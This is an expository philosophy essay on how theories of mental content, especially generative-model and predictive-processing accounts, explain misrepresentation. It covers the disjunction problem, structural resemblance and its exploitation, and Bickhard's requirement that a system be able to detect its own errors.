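# Misrepresentation and self-detected error in generative-model theories of mental content

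## What do "misrepresentation" and "generative model" mean?

A representation misrepresents when it is inaccurate about the thing it stands for. Beliefs, memories and perceptions can all be wrong, so a theory of how a mind represents the world also has to explain how it can misrepresent the world. One family of theories holds that a mind represents its surroundings through a generative model, an internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory input. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, illustrates misrepresentation on such a theory with a person who mistakes the tiger in front of them for a plush toy.

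### Vehicle, content and target

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a mental representation as an inner surrogate for some external thing. Cognitive scientists appeal to these surrogates to explain behaviour towards the things they stand for. The person in front of the tiger has such a surrogate, and to describe her mistake we need separate terms for three parts of the situation.

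The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, in her case a pattern of activity in her brain. The content is what must be the case for the representation to be accurate, in her case that there is a plush toy ahead. The target is what she is using the representation to represent on this occasion, which is whatever is in front of her. Here that is a tiger. She misrepresents because the content does not fit the target. The vehicle is not part of this mismatch, and a neuroscientist could describe every neuron in the pattern without finding anything false. The same content would be accurate about a different target, for example if she were looking at a shelf in a toy shop.

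A false representation is also different from no representation. If the person were in a dreamless sleep in front of the tiger, she would have no view about what was ahead of her, and so no mistaken view. The waking person is wrong only because her brain state has a definite content that the tiger does not satisfy. A theory of content must therefore explain both why a state has any content and why it has the particular content it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists these as separate tasks.

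Many philosophers go further and treat the capacity for error as a condition of representing anything. Measles causes spots, and in one sense of "means" the spots on Colleen's skin mean that she has measles. But if she doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles in that sense; they were a sign of something else, so they weren't in error. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is healthy, and is then false. Thoughts can be false in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* shows with the same example. The difficulty is to explain how meaning that allows error arises from the kind that spots have, using only what a natural scientist would accept.

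### The disjunction problem

According to what philosophers call the crude causal theory, a mental representation stands for whatever reliably causes it. For example, the representation COW, written in capitals by convention, means cow because cows reliably cause it.

Now suppose a horse on a dark night also triggers COW, an example that Scott (2001), in *The Psychological Implausibility of Naturalized Content*, takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. We would ordinarily call this a mistake. But on the crude causal theory, a representation means whatever causes it, so COW means "cow or horse on a dark night" and is true of the horse. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

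Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, gives two reasons why it doesn't help the theory to say that cows trigger COW reliably and horses do so only by accident. First, any causal route becomes reliable once its circumstances are described in enough detail. If a horse triggers COW on a dark night, then a horse at exactly that angle on a night exactly that dark will trigger it every time. Second, some errors are systematic. A person who always mistakes shrews for mice has a reliable route from shrews to MOUSE, and is wrong every time she uses it.

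Fodor also raised two objections to restricting the theory to good viewing conditions, which looks more promising because perhaps only cows trigger COW in daylight and at close range. First, one could just as well conclude that COW means "cow in daylight at close range". Second, even if COW means "cow" in daylight, we still need to explain why it keeps that meaning after dark, when both cows and horses trigger it.

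Replacing causes with correlations doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If cows account for 95 of every 100 occurrences of COW and dark-night horses for the other 5, then given an occurrence of COW, the probability of a cow is 0.95 and the probability of a cow or a dark-night horse is 1. A disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts, so a theory that assigns each representation its most probable cause can never rank "cow" above the disjunction. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem, and others could handle the related distality problem, which is to explain why COW is about the cow and not about the pattern of light that the cow throws on the retina, but none could handle both.

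Philosophers have mostly responded by adding a requirement beyond causation. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which leaves room for error because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use a representation. A frog snaps its tongue in response to a visual signal, and this fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means food, and it is false when something inedible sets it off. Fodor relies only on causes but ranks them, arguing that horses trigger COW only because cows do, whereas cows would still trigger it if horses never did.

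None of these answers is generally accepted. Each has technical problems, and critics suspect that several presuppose the meaning they are meant to explain. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, objects to the historical answers in particular because, he argues, a system's past makes no causal difference to what it can do now.

The problem also arises in machine learning, where researchers call almost any internal encoding a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider studies in which different AI models, given the same inputs, arrange their internal activity in similar ways. They argue that this similarity cannot by itself settle what the activity represents, for the same reason that COW's correlation with cows could not settle what COW represents.

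### Structural representation

Theories built on generative models start instead from resemblance. This resemblance has to lie in how parts are arranged rather than in appearance, since nothing in a brain is orange or striped.

O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, give the definition that Gładziejewski adopts. Take a collection of objects V with certain relations among them, and another collection O with relations of its own. The two systems resemble each other structurally if, for at least some of the objects and relations in V, one can pair each object with exactly one object in O and each relation with exactly one relation in O, so that whenever a relation holds among objects in V, its partner holds among the partner objects in O. If f pairs up the objects and g pairs up the relations, the condition for a relation R between two objects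 is:

if R(a, b) holds in V, then g(R) holds between f(a) and f(b) in O.

A map with three landmarks satisfies it. The dots A′, B′ and C′ stand for a station, a church and a bridge. On the paper, A′ is 2 centimetres to the left of B′, and B′ is 5 centimetres to the left of C′. "Left of" on the paper corresponds to "west of" on the ground, and "nearer to" on the paper corresponds to "nearer to" on the ground. If the map is accurate, the station is west of the church, the church is west of the bridge, and the church is nearer to the station than to the bridge. A traveller who has never visited the town can work this out from the map.

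Under this definition, the paired relations can be of different kinds. A map can show height by colour, so that "darker than" on the paper corresponds to "higher than" on the ground. The definition also requires only some objects and some relations to match, so a metro map that keeps the stations in order but distorts all the distances still resembles the network. Other features of the map, such as the typeface of its labels, need not correspond to anything.

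A structural representation is one whose parts are related to each other in ways that mirror the relations among the parts of what it represents. In a generative model, the mirrored relations are causal and probabilistic. For example, tigers tend to produce certain sights and sounds, are more common in some places than in others, and affect the behaviour of people nearby. A generative model of a world with tigers has variables that are related to one another, and to the predicted input, in corresponding ways. How nerve tissue might encode such relations is a partly open empirical question, which Gładziejewski leaves to neuroscience.

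### Prediction and its errors

A brain has no direct access to objects such as tigers, so it has to infer the causes of its sensory signals. Those signals alone don't determine what caused them. A tiger and a good toy can produce much the same image, and a single tiger looks quite different in sunlight and in fog.

Bayes' rule states how a reasoner should weigh the possibilities. Write h for a hypothesis about what is causing the current input and s for the input itself:

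P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the input arrives. P(s | h) is the likelihood, the probability of receiving this input if the hypothesis is true. P(h | s) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the input. Dividing by P(s), the overall probability of the input, makes the posteriors of all the competing hypotheses add up to 1.

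An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. A visitor to a toy shop sees something large and striped and considers only two hypotheses: a tiger, with a prior of 1 per cent, and a toy, with a prior of 99 per cent. If the stripes are equally probable under both hypotheses, seeing them leaves these probabilities unchanged. The thing then roars, which a tiger would do in those few seconds with probability 0.5 and a toy with probability 0.001. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.005 for the tiger and 0.00099 for the toy, and dividing each by their sum puts the probability of a tiger at about 83 per cent. Before the roar, a visitor who followed the rule perfectly would have judged the thing a toy even if it was a tiger.

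A generative model contains the priors of the hidden causes and the likelihoods of the inputs they produce, which are the two quantities on the top line of the rule. It is called generative because one can run it forwards, from a supposed cause to the input that cause would produce. The model is a standing structure, while a hypothesis is the current setting of its variables, such as "tiger, close, facing this way". Working out the exact posterior often takes too much computation, so a system may have to use an approximation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the approximation is from the exact posterior.

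Predictive processing, which Gładziejewski calls predictive coding, is the theory that brains reason this way, at least approximately, by predicting their own input. The brain uses its current hypothesis to predict the signals about to arrive from the senses. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual input. On a common version of the theory, only this error travels up from the senses to the higher levels of the brain, so the world influences perception only by correcting the brain's predictions. A correct hypothesis will on average leave a smaller error than its rivals. For example, the tiger hypothesis predicts a roar better than the toy hypothesis does.

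How much a prediction error counts depends on the signal's precision, which is its estimated reliability. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of the signal's variance, so a signal with four times the variance has a quarter of the precision. An unexpected movement seen in clear daylight gives the brain a stronger reason to revise its hypothesis than the same movement seen in thick fog. Because precision is itself an estimate, the brain can trust a poor signal too much or a good one too little, and so revise its hypothesis at the wrong times.

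A system can reduce its prediction error in two ways. In perceptual inference, it revises its current hypothesis until the predictions fit the input, as when the visitor hears the roar and stops seeing a toy. In active inference, it acts to make the input fit the prediction. For example, someone who expects soft synthetic fur may reach out and touch it, and will feel what they expected if the thing is a toy. Some writers, especially those whose theories derive from statistical physics, use "active inference" for a more general principle that covers both perception and action. Gładziejewski uses the narrower sense, which covers only action. In practice, perceptual and active inference alternate, because people act on what they perceive and their actions change what they perceive next.

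Large language models also learn by prediction, but from text instead of sensory signals. Landau and Keren note that engineers train them on internet-scale data with objectives such as predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next.

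## How can something that represents by resemblance be wrong?

On the crude causal theory, a representation can never be wrong, because it means whatever causes it. Theories based on resemblance face a similar problem. If a structure represents whatever it resembles, then it doesn't represent the things it fails to resemble, and it accurately represents the things it does resemble.

A map shows a road with three towns. The road passes through A, then C, then B, but the mapmaker has drawn their dots in the order A′, B′, C′ from left to right. "Left of" on the paper corresponds to "before" on the road. The map gets two of the three pairs of towns right, since A comes before both B and C. It gets the third pair wrong, because B′ is to the left of C′ although B comes after C. Anyone who drove with this map would call it a bad map of the road.

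But another road may have three towns in exactly the order drawn, and the map fits that road perfectly. If no such road exists, we can imagine one. Anyone who thinks maps represent whatever they resemble must therefore conclude that this is a good map of a different road, and that the mapmaker has misrepresented nothing. Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, accept that the same would hold for generative models. If each model represented only the hypothetical world with exactly its structure, no model could misrepresent anything, and arguably none would represent anything.

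We can also make the map correct without looking for another road, by pairing B′ with C and C′ with B. The dots from left to right then stand for A, C and B, which is the order of the towns. Three dots can be paired with three towns in six ways, and whatever order the towns come in, one of the six makes the map correct. A human reader knows which pairing to use from the letters printed beside the dots, but those letters stand for the towns by convention, not by resemblance.

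### Why resemblance is too cheap

Suppose we stipulate that A′ stands for A, B′ for B and C′ for C. "Left of" now gives the wrong order, but the dots are related in other ways too. If A′ is the largest dot, C′ the next largest and B′ the smallest, then "larger than" matches the order along the road.

Shea (2018), in *Structural Correspondence*, gives a general recipe for finding such a relation, using a group of macaques with a dominance hierarchy. Take any collection of objects equal in number to the macaques, and let I be any pairing of the objects with the animals. Write H(x, y) for "x ranks above y". Then define a relation V on the objects:

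V(a, b) holds exactly when H(I(a), I(b)) holds.

V mirrors the hierarchy because we defined it to do so. We can define such a relation for any pairing and any hierarchy, provided that any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Three dots form nine ordered pairs, counting each dot paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. For any relation we choose among three towns, one of the 512 will match it. Shea points out that, by the same reasoning, the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India.

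Resemblance also runs in both directions, while representation does not. A town and its map resemble each other, but the town doesn't represent the map. Two prints of the same map match perfectly, yet neither is a map of the other. Some theorists prefer a looser correspondence called a homomorphism, which lets two parts of the vehicle stand for the same thing. A homomorphism is not always reversible, but it doesn't obviously allow for error. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, argue against the philosopher Andreas Bartels that homomorphism fails to account for misrepresentation in science.

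Most defenders of structural representation respond by adding that the system must exploit the resemblance. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, Shea (2014) argues that a structural match can help to fix content only if the system uses it. His later work gives two conditions for a usable match. The system's processing must respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks. The relation that links the pebbles to India is contrived, and nobody can see it at a glance. On the colonial Survey of India's map sheets, by contrast, users can readily see distances on paper, and these corresponded to distances on the ground, which mattered to the administration.

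These conditions exclude many matches that an observer could find in an animal. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could rank the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, and the ranking would mirror a real relation among the predators. But a monkey responds to the call it hears without comparing it with the others, so the match doesn't affect its behavior. Similarly, a structure inside a language model may mirror the world without contributing to the model's performance.

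The usual example of an exploited resemblance comes from place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is at a particular spot. This alone doesn't make the cells a map, because it involves no relation between them. But cells for neighbouring spots also tend to activate each other, and before the rat sets off, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it could take. Shea supposes, simplifying the evidence, that the rat follows the route with the shortest sequence. Its choice then depends on a match between co-activation among cells and nearness among places. Exploitation also supplies the direction that resemblance lacks, since the rat uses its cells to get around the arena and not the reverse.

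### What makes this road the target?

The map can be wrong about this road only if something makes the road its target whether or not the map fits it. Cummins (1996) argues in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* that error is possible only if what determines a representation's target is independent of what determines its content.

His example is a chess program that is considering a sequence of three moves and needs to represent the position they would lead to. By mistake, it constructs an array of pieces and squares that describes a different position, a stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move and the game is drawn. The program therefore rejects a move for leading to a stalemate that would not occur. The array represents the stalemate perfectly, and it is an error only because the program needed to represent the position after the three moves.

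On Cummins's account, a representation's target depends on the state of the world and on the function of the mechanism that produces the representation, which he calls an intender. For example, a chess program may have a mechanism for recording the current position. The rest of the program treats whatever this mechanism stores as the current position, but the board determines what the position really is. The same representation can be an error in one intender and correct in another. When a bell makes Pavlov's dog represent food, the dog is not in error if the representation comes from a mechanism for representing what to expect, but it would be if the mechanism were for representing the present sound. Similarly, the map with the towns in the order A, B, C is accurate about some other road, and becomes an error when a driver applies it to this one.

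On this view, if no mechanism has the function of representing anything in particular, there is no error, only a structure that matches some things and not others. Even a definite target may not settle whether a representation is correct, because we can grant that the map's target is this road and still call the map correct by pairing B′ with C. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, makes this objection about the chess array, which could stand for any position on a suitable reading. She holds that correctness also depends on a rule for reading the representation, which comes from the system that uses it. When a honeybee turns its dance by 20 degrees, the nectar direction it signals also turns by 20 degrees, and other bees have evolved to read the dance by this rule. If the user's rule played no part, a representation could count as correct even when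 using it made the system break down.

Shea uses success to settle both the target and the reading rule. He starts from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces reliably in varied conditions and that some form of feedback has reinforced. A rat, for example, can start from many points and take many routes to reach a place where it has found food. The rat's place cells correspond to the world in many ways, but only the correspondence that directly explains how the rat gets there fixes their content.

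The correspondence that determines a map's content need not be the one that fits best. Even if co-activation among the cells matched differences in light intensity across the arena more accurately than distances, Shea argues, it would still represent distances, because light could explain the rat's choice of route only through its correlation with places. This answers the original difficulty, because a map's content doesn't shift to whatever the map fits best. The correspondence with distance can be imperfect and still explain the rat's success. If co-activation with a certain delay means that two places are 1 centimetre apart, and they are actually 3 centimetres apart, the map misrepresents the distance.

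*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) gives a causal account of exploitation, in which the degree of structural similarity between a vehicle and its target causally affects how well the system performs. The paper counts one variable as a cause of another if changing the first, and nothing else that affects the second, would change the second. Suppose a rat has learned its way around a maze that has no landmarks. If someone rearranges the maze overnight, the similarity falls although nothing in the rat's brain has changed, and the rat runs its old route without reaching the food.

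On their account, a component's function is what it contributes to the capacity of the larger mechanism. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a noise, because pumping is its contribution to circulation. The rat's map contributes to navigating the maze the rat is in, so that maze is the map's target. A closer resemblance to a maze in the next room would not help the rat.

If target and content both depend on success, there is a limit to how wrong a representation can be. Place cells that had never helped a rat navigate would not misrepresent its surroundings, because they would have no content based on an exploited resemblance. Even when a rat does navigate successfully, several correspondences with slightly different scales may explain its success equally well, and Shea accepts that the content is then indeterminate to that extent.

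Another objection is that resemblance now explains very little. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, argue that use narrows down the content of every kind of representation, including simple detectors. A cell in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and breaking this link would spoil the frog's hunting just as rearranging the maze spoils the rat's search. They conclude that structural representations are no better than detectors at securing a definite content. In *Millikan’s Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea similarly questions whether the structural match explains anything substantial in Millikan's theory, which uses biological function to explain error.

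The objection seems right that resemblance alone can't determine the target. But resemblance does contribute to content. Shea points out that if a new place cell that had no sensitivity of its own to location joined the rat's network, its connections to the other cells would give it a place to represent. A detector that worked alone could not acquire content in this way.

Kiefer and Hohwy propose that a structural representation primarily stands for a possible world. They want content to include more than the things a system deals with physically, since people also reason about imaginary places and find routes through them. In perception and action, we can then compare the possible world with the actual one. A model misrepresents its target when their structures partly differ but are still similar enough overall for the system to exploit the similarity.

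The appeal of this idea is easier to see with more than three towns. A road with twenty towns has 190 pairs of towns, and a map that swaps two neighbouring towns gets the order of one pair wrong and the other 189 right. Those 189 correct pairs are a good reason to call it a map of this road with a mistake in it.

But overall similarity cannot pick the target by itself, because a road with those two towns swapped would match all 190 pairs. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise that misrepresentation needs an independent standard of comparison, which they say could be the actual world or one described in a work of fiction. The background similarity separates misrepresentation from a failure to represent, because a model with too little similarity to the world has no content about the world that could be wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy expect this boundary to be gradual, so that a model represents the world only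 vaguely early in learning and acquires definite hypotheses later.

### A wrong map and a wrong position

A driver with a perfect map can also be wrong about where she is on it. Kiefer and Hohwy distinguish this error from a fault in the map itself, and Gładziejewski uses the same distinction in his account of misrepresentation. In a system with a generative model, the model corresponds to the map and the current hypothesis to where the driver thinks she is. Someone who mistakes a tiger for a plush toy may know exactly how tigers look, sound and behave, in which case her model is accurate and only her hypothesis is false. Someone else may correctly recognise the tiger but have a model in which tigers never roar.

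Either error can occur without the other, but a wrong map sometimes makes a wrong position unavoidable. If the map leaves out town C, a driver in C who must mark her position has to mark it in the wrong place. Cummins, in *More about Error*, a later chapter of his book, calls this a forced error, because the system has no correct representation available. A person who has never heard of shrews may be forced to classify one as a mouse, and needs a richer set of categories to avoid the mistake. A zoologist who takes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, since she could have classified it correctly by looking more carefully.

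Errors in a map come in degrees because a map contains many relations, and some can match while others don't. The map of three towns gets two pairs out of three right. Distances allow finer differences. A map that puts a town 1 kilometre from its true location is more accurate than one that puts it 10 kilometres away. In an example from Kiefer and Hohwy, ink spilled on a map adds features that correspond to nothing on the ground, and a larger spill adds more.

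These comparisons make sense only once we have settled how to read the map. Suppose the dots run B′, C′, A′ from left to right, the reverse of the towns' actual order. The map gets every pair wrong if "left of" means "before", but gets every pair right if it means "after".

A claim about position is true or false. A driver who thinks she is in B may be 1 kilometre away or 50, but being close doesn't make her belief partly true. Cummins draws the same contrast between accuracy, which comes in degrees, and truth, which he thinks is very hard to treat as a matter of degree.

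### Is every failure a misrepresentation?

If success helps to fix what a representation is about, every failed action may seem to reveal an error. Bickhard's theory comes closest to accepting this. As Gładziejewski explains in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Bickhard holds that the most basic representations are internal indications that certain actions are possible. Each indication presupposes that the conditions for the action's success hold, and it is false if they don't. If an action based on a representation fails, that is a sign that the representation was false.

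But suppose a rat has an accurate map of a maze and doesn't reach the food because its leg gives way. It would be odd to conclude that the rat was mistaken about the layout. A defender of Bickhard could reply that the rat's state had a broader content, roughly that running this route would work now, and that this was false. The reply preserves the link between failure and error, but we could then no longer tell from the fact that the representation was false whether the rat had the wrong map or a bad leg.

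A representation can also be wrong without causing failure. Cummins describes a field mouse in a place where crows greatly outnumber hawks. A fast recognition system that mistakes many crows for hawks, but never a hawk for a crow, may keep the mouse safer than a slower, more accurate one. Each crow the mouse takes for a hawk is still an error, and wastes its time and energy. A perfectly accurate map can be useless because it has too much detail to read. Cummins concludes that we shouldn't define accuracy as effectiveness, because we could then no longer say that accuracy sometimes takes too many resources to be worth pursuing.

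Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account doesn't require that definition. To find out whether the map caused a failure, we can ask whether a more accurate map would have led to success with everything else unchanged. It would have for the rat in the rearranged maze, but not for the rat with the bad leg. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also say that greater similarity improves performance only up to a point. Beyond that, the extra detail may take too many resources to use, or it may reflect accidents in past data that won't recur. Performance can then fall while accuracy rises, which would be impossible if error and failure were the same.

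In Shea's theory, content depends on the successes that explain why a behaviour persists, so a failure today neither changes what the representation means nor makes it false. Prey animals often run from harmless noises, but the behaviour persists because of the much rarer occasions when a predator is present.

A system can succeed because of its errors, which gives Cummins another reason to keep targets independent of success. A chess program may misjudge where a move leads, reject the move for that reason, and win as a result. A single lucky win is no problem for Shea, because his theory concerns outcomes that a system achieves reliably, but errors that reliably cancel out are harder for him to explain. Suppose a rat's map doubled every distance and its motor system halved every distance it received from the map. The rat would reach its food every time, and feedback would reinforce the whole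 arrangement. If success determines how to read the map, its distances are correct but drawn to a different scale. That may be right, but it means that a distortion doesn't count as an error if the rest of the system has always compensated for it.

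## Why ask that a system be able to detect its own errors?

In the examples so far, an outside observer identifies the error. We can compare a map with a road, or a rat's place cells with a maze, because we can look at both. The rat has only its place cells and what happens to it when it runs. The philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a theory of representation must also explain how the system itself could discover that it is wrong. He calls this the criterion of system-detectable error. An error is system-detectable if the representing system can register it and use it, for example to change what it does next.

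### Bickhard's argument

A car's fuel gauge represents the petrol level for the driver. If the needle sticks at "full", the driver will be wrong about the petrol, but it would be odd to say the car is wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard looks for a kind of representation that doesn't need someone like the driver to interpret it. His argument has three premises.

The first premise is that a state represents something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system. Bickhard reasons that a state can be correct for a system only if it can also be in error for it. Someone who thinks a belief can be false whether or not the believer could ever find out will reject this premise because of the words "for that system". Bickhard answers that the falsehood would then exist only in an observer's description, and we would still have to explain how the observer's own states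 represent anything.

The second premise is that a system can learn from its errors only if it can detect them. If a rat's map shows a gap where there is a wall, the rat won't correct the map unless something in the rat responds to the collision. A system without this capacity would be limited to what evolution or a designer had built into it. This premise is much harder to deny, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because it leaves open whether a system that never learned could still represent something.

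The third premise is that no system can inspect the causal dependencies or the evolutionary history that, on the usual theories, give its states their content. To find an error on those theories, the system would have to compare what its state should represent with what is in front of it. That requires independent access to the thing in front of it, which is what we were trying to explain. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) connects this to an old sceptical argument that nobody can step outside their own mind to check their representations against the world. Philosophers often set the sceptical argument aside as insoluble. Bickhard thinks they shouldn't, because its conclusion would make learning from error impossible, and animals do learn from error. He blames the theories of content that require this comparison.

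### The case against causes and histories

Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem was that horses trigger COW only because cows do. An observer who could see all the animals, and who knew what would trigger COW in other circumstances, could use this dependence to identify the mistakes. A person who takes a horse for a cow on a dark night cannot use it to detect the error.

Bickhard also offers a counterexample to Fodor's condition. A transmitter molecule docks with a receptor on the surface of a cell and triggers useful activity inside. A poison that mimics the transmitter docks with the same receptor and triggers activity too. The poison can do this only because the transmitter can, whereas the transmitter would work just as well if the poison didn't exist. Fodor's theory explains mistaking a horse for a cow by the same kind of dependency. But the poisoned cell has only malfunctioned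 and hasn't mistaken one molecule for another, so Fodor's condition doesn't distinguish false representation from functional breakdown. The example shows that Fodor needs to add something to his dependency, which is only a partial criterion, but it doesn't show that the missing part is detectable error.

Dretske and Millikan appeal to the function a state acquired through learning or evolution. Suppose a pebble sets off a signal that flies normally set off in a frog. Bickhard asks whether the frog could know the signal's evolutionary history and compare it with the present case. He also uses Millikan's example of a lion that comes into existence by chance and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. If function depends on history, the new lion's heart has no function, although it pumps blood exactly as the zoo lion's does. Bickhard concludes that the zoo lion's history can't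 help it detect errors.

Bickhard's objection to Dretske goes further and seems less secure. Dretske holds that learning gives an internal state control of some behaviour because of what the state correlates with. Bickhard replies that only an observer can see the correlation, so it can't cause anything in the animal. But if food tends to arrive when an animal acts on a certain signal, reinforcement can strengthen the link between signal and action without the animal knowing about the correlation. That history can explain how the animal came to be wired as it is, even if the animal can't consult it now.

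Theories based on resemblance don't automatically do better. Cummins describes a toy car steered through a maze by a peg that follows a groove in a moving card. Bickhard points out that a car that read magnetic changes along the groove instead of its shape would extract a different structure from the same card. And if we wanted the car to hit a particular wall, a card that steered it safely through the maze would be the wrong one. The accounts of exploitation by Shea and by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can answer both points, because how the system uses the card determines which structure matters and what it is for. But a car with the wrong card still has no way to detect the error.

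For this reason, Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adopts error detection from Bickhard as one of four conditions a mechanism must meet to represent something. The mechanism must also contain a structure that resembles the object it represents, and that structure must guide action and be able to do so without causal contact with the object.

### Errors as unexpected outcomes

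Bickhard's own theory, interactivism, starts from the need to choose between actions. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue and eat. If it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably do better to jump into the water. To choose, the frog needs some internal indication of what it could do, separate from doing it, and of how each action would turn out.

If the expected outcome were an external event, such as the fly being eaten, the frog would have to represent that event, and the explanation would be circular. Bickhard therefore takes the expected outcome to be an internal state of the frog. He compares the indications to pointers in a computer program, which direct processing to a location without describing what is there. Visual activity that usually accompanies flies sets up a pointer to the tongue-flicking routine, and a second pointer links that routine to the internal state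 in which it should end. The frog flicks its tongue and either enters that state or doesn't. Either result is internal to the frog, so it can influence what the frog does next.

According to Bickhard, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, and doesn't represent flies at all. The visual activity that correlates with flies only puts the frog in contact with its surroundings. The frog presupposes the conditions for success without explicitly representing them, much as someone who sits down presupposes that the chair will hold.

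A failed action doesn't show which presupposition was false, and a successful one can also be uninformative. If the frog expects only the state that follows swallowing something, then a metal pellet will produce that state, and the indication was true. We could say instead that the frog expects the later effects of a meal, so the pellet exposes an error. But we would need evidence that the frog has this expectation, rather than attributing it to the frog because we know that pellets aren't food.

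Bickhard explains how anything could represent a whole object by combining many such indications. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, chew it or drop it, and each of these actions leads to opportunities for the others. These possibilities all remain when the block goes into the toy box, but not when it burns. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have this stable web of expectations. A larger web gives the child more ways to discover a mistake, since something that looks like a block may fail to behave like one when she picks it up.

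### Detection by inconsistency

In a 1990 passage that Buckner (2022) quotes in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Fodor came close to Bickhard's criterion. Frogs cannot tell metal pellets, or bee-bees, from flies and snap at both, and Fodor thought it important that "they are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever". Macbeth, by contrast, sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger, but he usually starts only when there is one, and he can recover from his mistake. Bielecka and Miłkowski remark in *Representationalism and Rationality* that Fodor did not explore the idea extensively.

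Bielecka and Miłkowski's own version, first given in a 2020 chapter, demands more than Bickhard's. They consider the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights. As the engine speeds up, the weights rise and partly close the steam valve. The governor responds to a discrepancy in speed, but they deny that it detects misrepresentation. If the belt that drives the weights begins to slip, the weights spin too slowly for the engine's actual speed and the valve opens further, but nothing in the governor registers that the weights no longer indicate the speed accurately.

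A more advanced controller could compare two or more independent indicators of speed. If their readings differed, that would be a sign that one of them was inaccurate, rather than that the engine was running too fast. Bielecka and Miłkowski hold that detecting a discrepancy counts as detecting misrepresentation only if the discrepancy affects a further mechanism that tracks accuracy in some way like this. Macbeth can detect his error because he can reach for the dagger he sees and feel nothing there.

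### Content that depends on future correction

Buckner gives error correction a larger role, arguing that it helps determine what a representation is about. He starts with a dilemma for Dretske. If a state represents whatever it correlated with perfectly during learning, then learners make no mistakes while learning, but almost all of them do. If a looser correlation is enough, then a bird's prey signal may have correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey in general and small dark moving specks, and its history doesn't determine which of these it represents.

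Buckner instead defines a representation's content by how learning would change it. On his theory, the content is the property that properly functioning error correction would most probably make the representation track better in the animal's environment, if it changed at all. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck will expect quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, the prediction error leads her to change how she recognises ducks, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking, without anyone having to tell her that the object was a decoy. Because such corrections would make her representation track ducks better, it already meant duck when she applied it to the decoy.

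The theory gives a natural account of children's mistakes. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't show that she made a mistake. Buckner says her representation meant cat because she would probably learn to exclude tigers from it. He accepts that such a representation might instead shift towards tigers or split in two, and that its content depends on which change is most likely in the child's actual environment.

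A correction can itself be mistaken. Buckner replies that bad corrections lead to further prediction errors and so tend not to last, and that only the stable result of learning determines content.

Buckner also applies the theory to a dispute about whether animals represent what others can see or only where others' eyes point. He, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber trained ravens to use a peephole to find food that an experimenter had hidden. The ravens then hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. Although they could see no other bird, they behaved as they did when a raven was watching through an open window, and differently from when the window was covered. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing, since they had no gaze to follow, but some sceptics remain unconvinced. The experiment tests whether ravens can extend a representation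 to a new cue, which is part of the flexibility Buckner has in mind, but it doesn't directly test whether they correct a representation after an error.

### Does the requirement exclude simple animals?

If representation requires the ability to detect one's own errors, a frog that can never learn to ignore pellets seems to represent nothing when it snaps at a fly. Many biologists and philosophers would find that requirement too strong.

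Buckner avoids this result by distinguishing several tiers of content. Natural selection may supply the simplest tier, basic associative learning may supply a second, and error correction may supply a third. He argues that an inflexible frog lacks only the third tier. Its signal may still have a more modest content, such as "small, dark, moving speck", in which case the frog is right about the pellet.

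Bickhard introduced the criterion, but he is more willing than later writers to attribute representation to simple organisms. One of his examples is a bacterium that keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. He finds a minimal form of representing in activity like this, because the activity anticipates conditions in which it will help keep the organism alive, and those conditions may not hold. Bielecka and Miłkowski treat following a chemical gradient as simple tracking that needs no representation. Both theories emphasise error detection, but for Bickhard it is enough that events violate what the organism is internally prepared for, while Bielecka and Miłkowski look for something that monitors accuracy.

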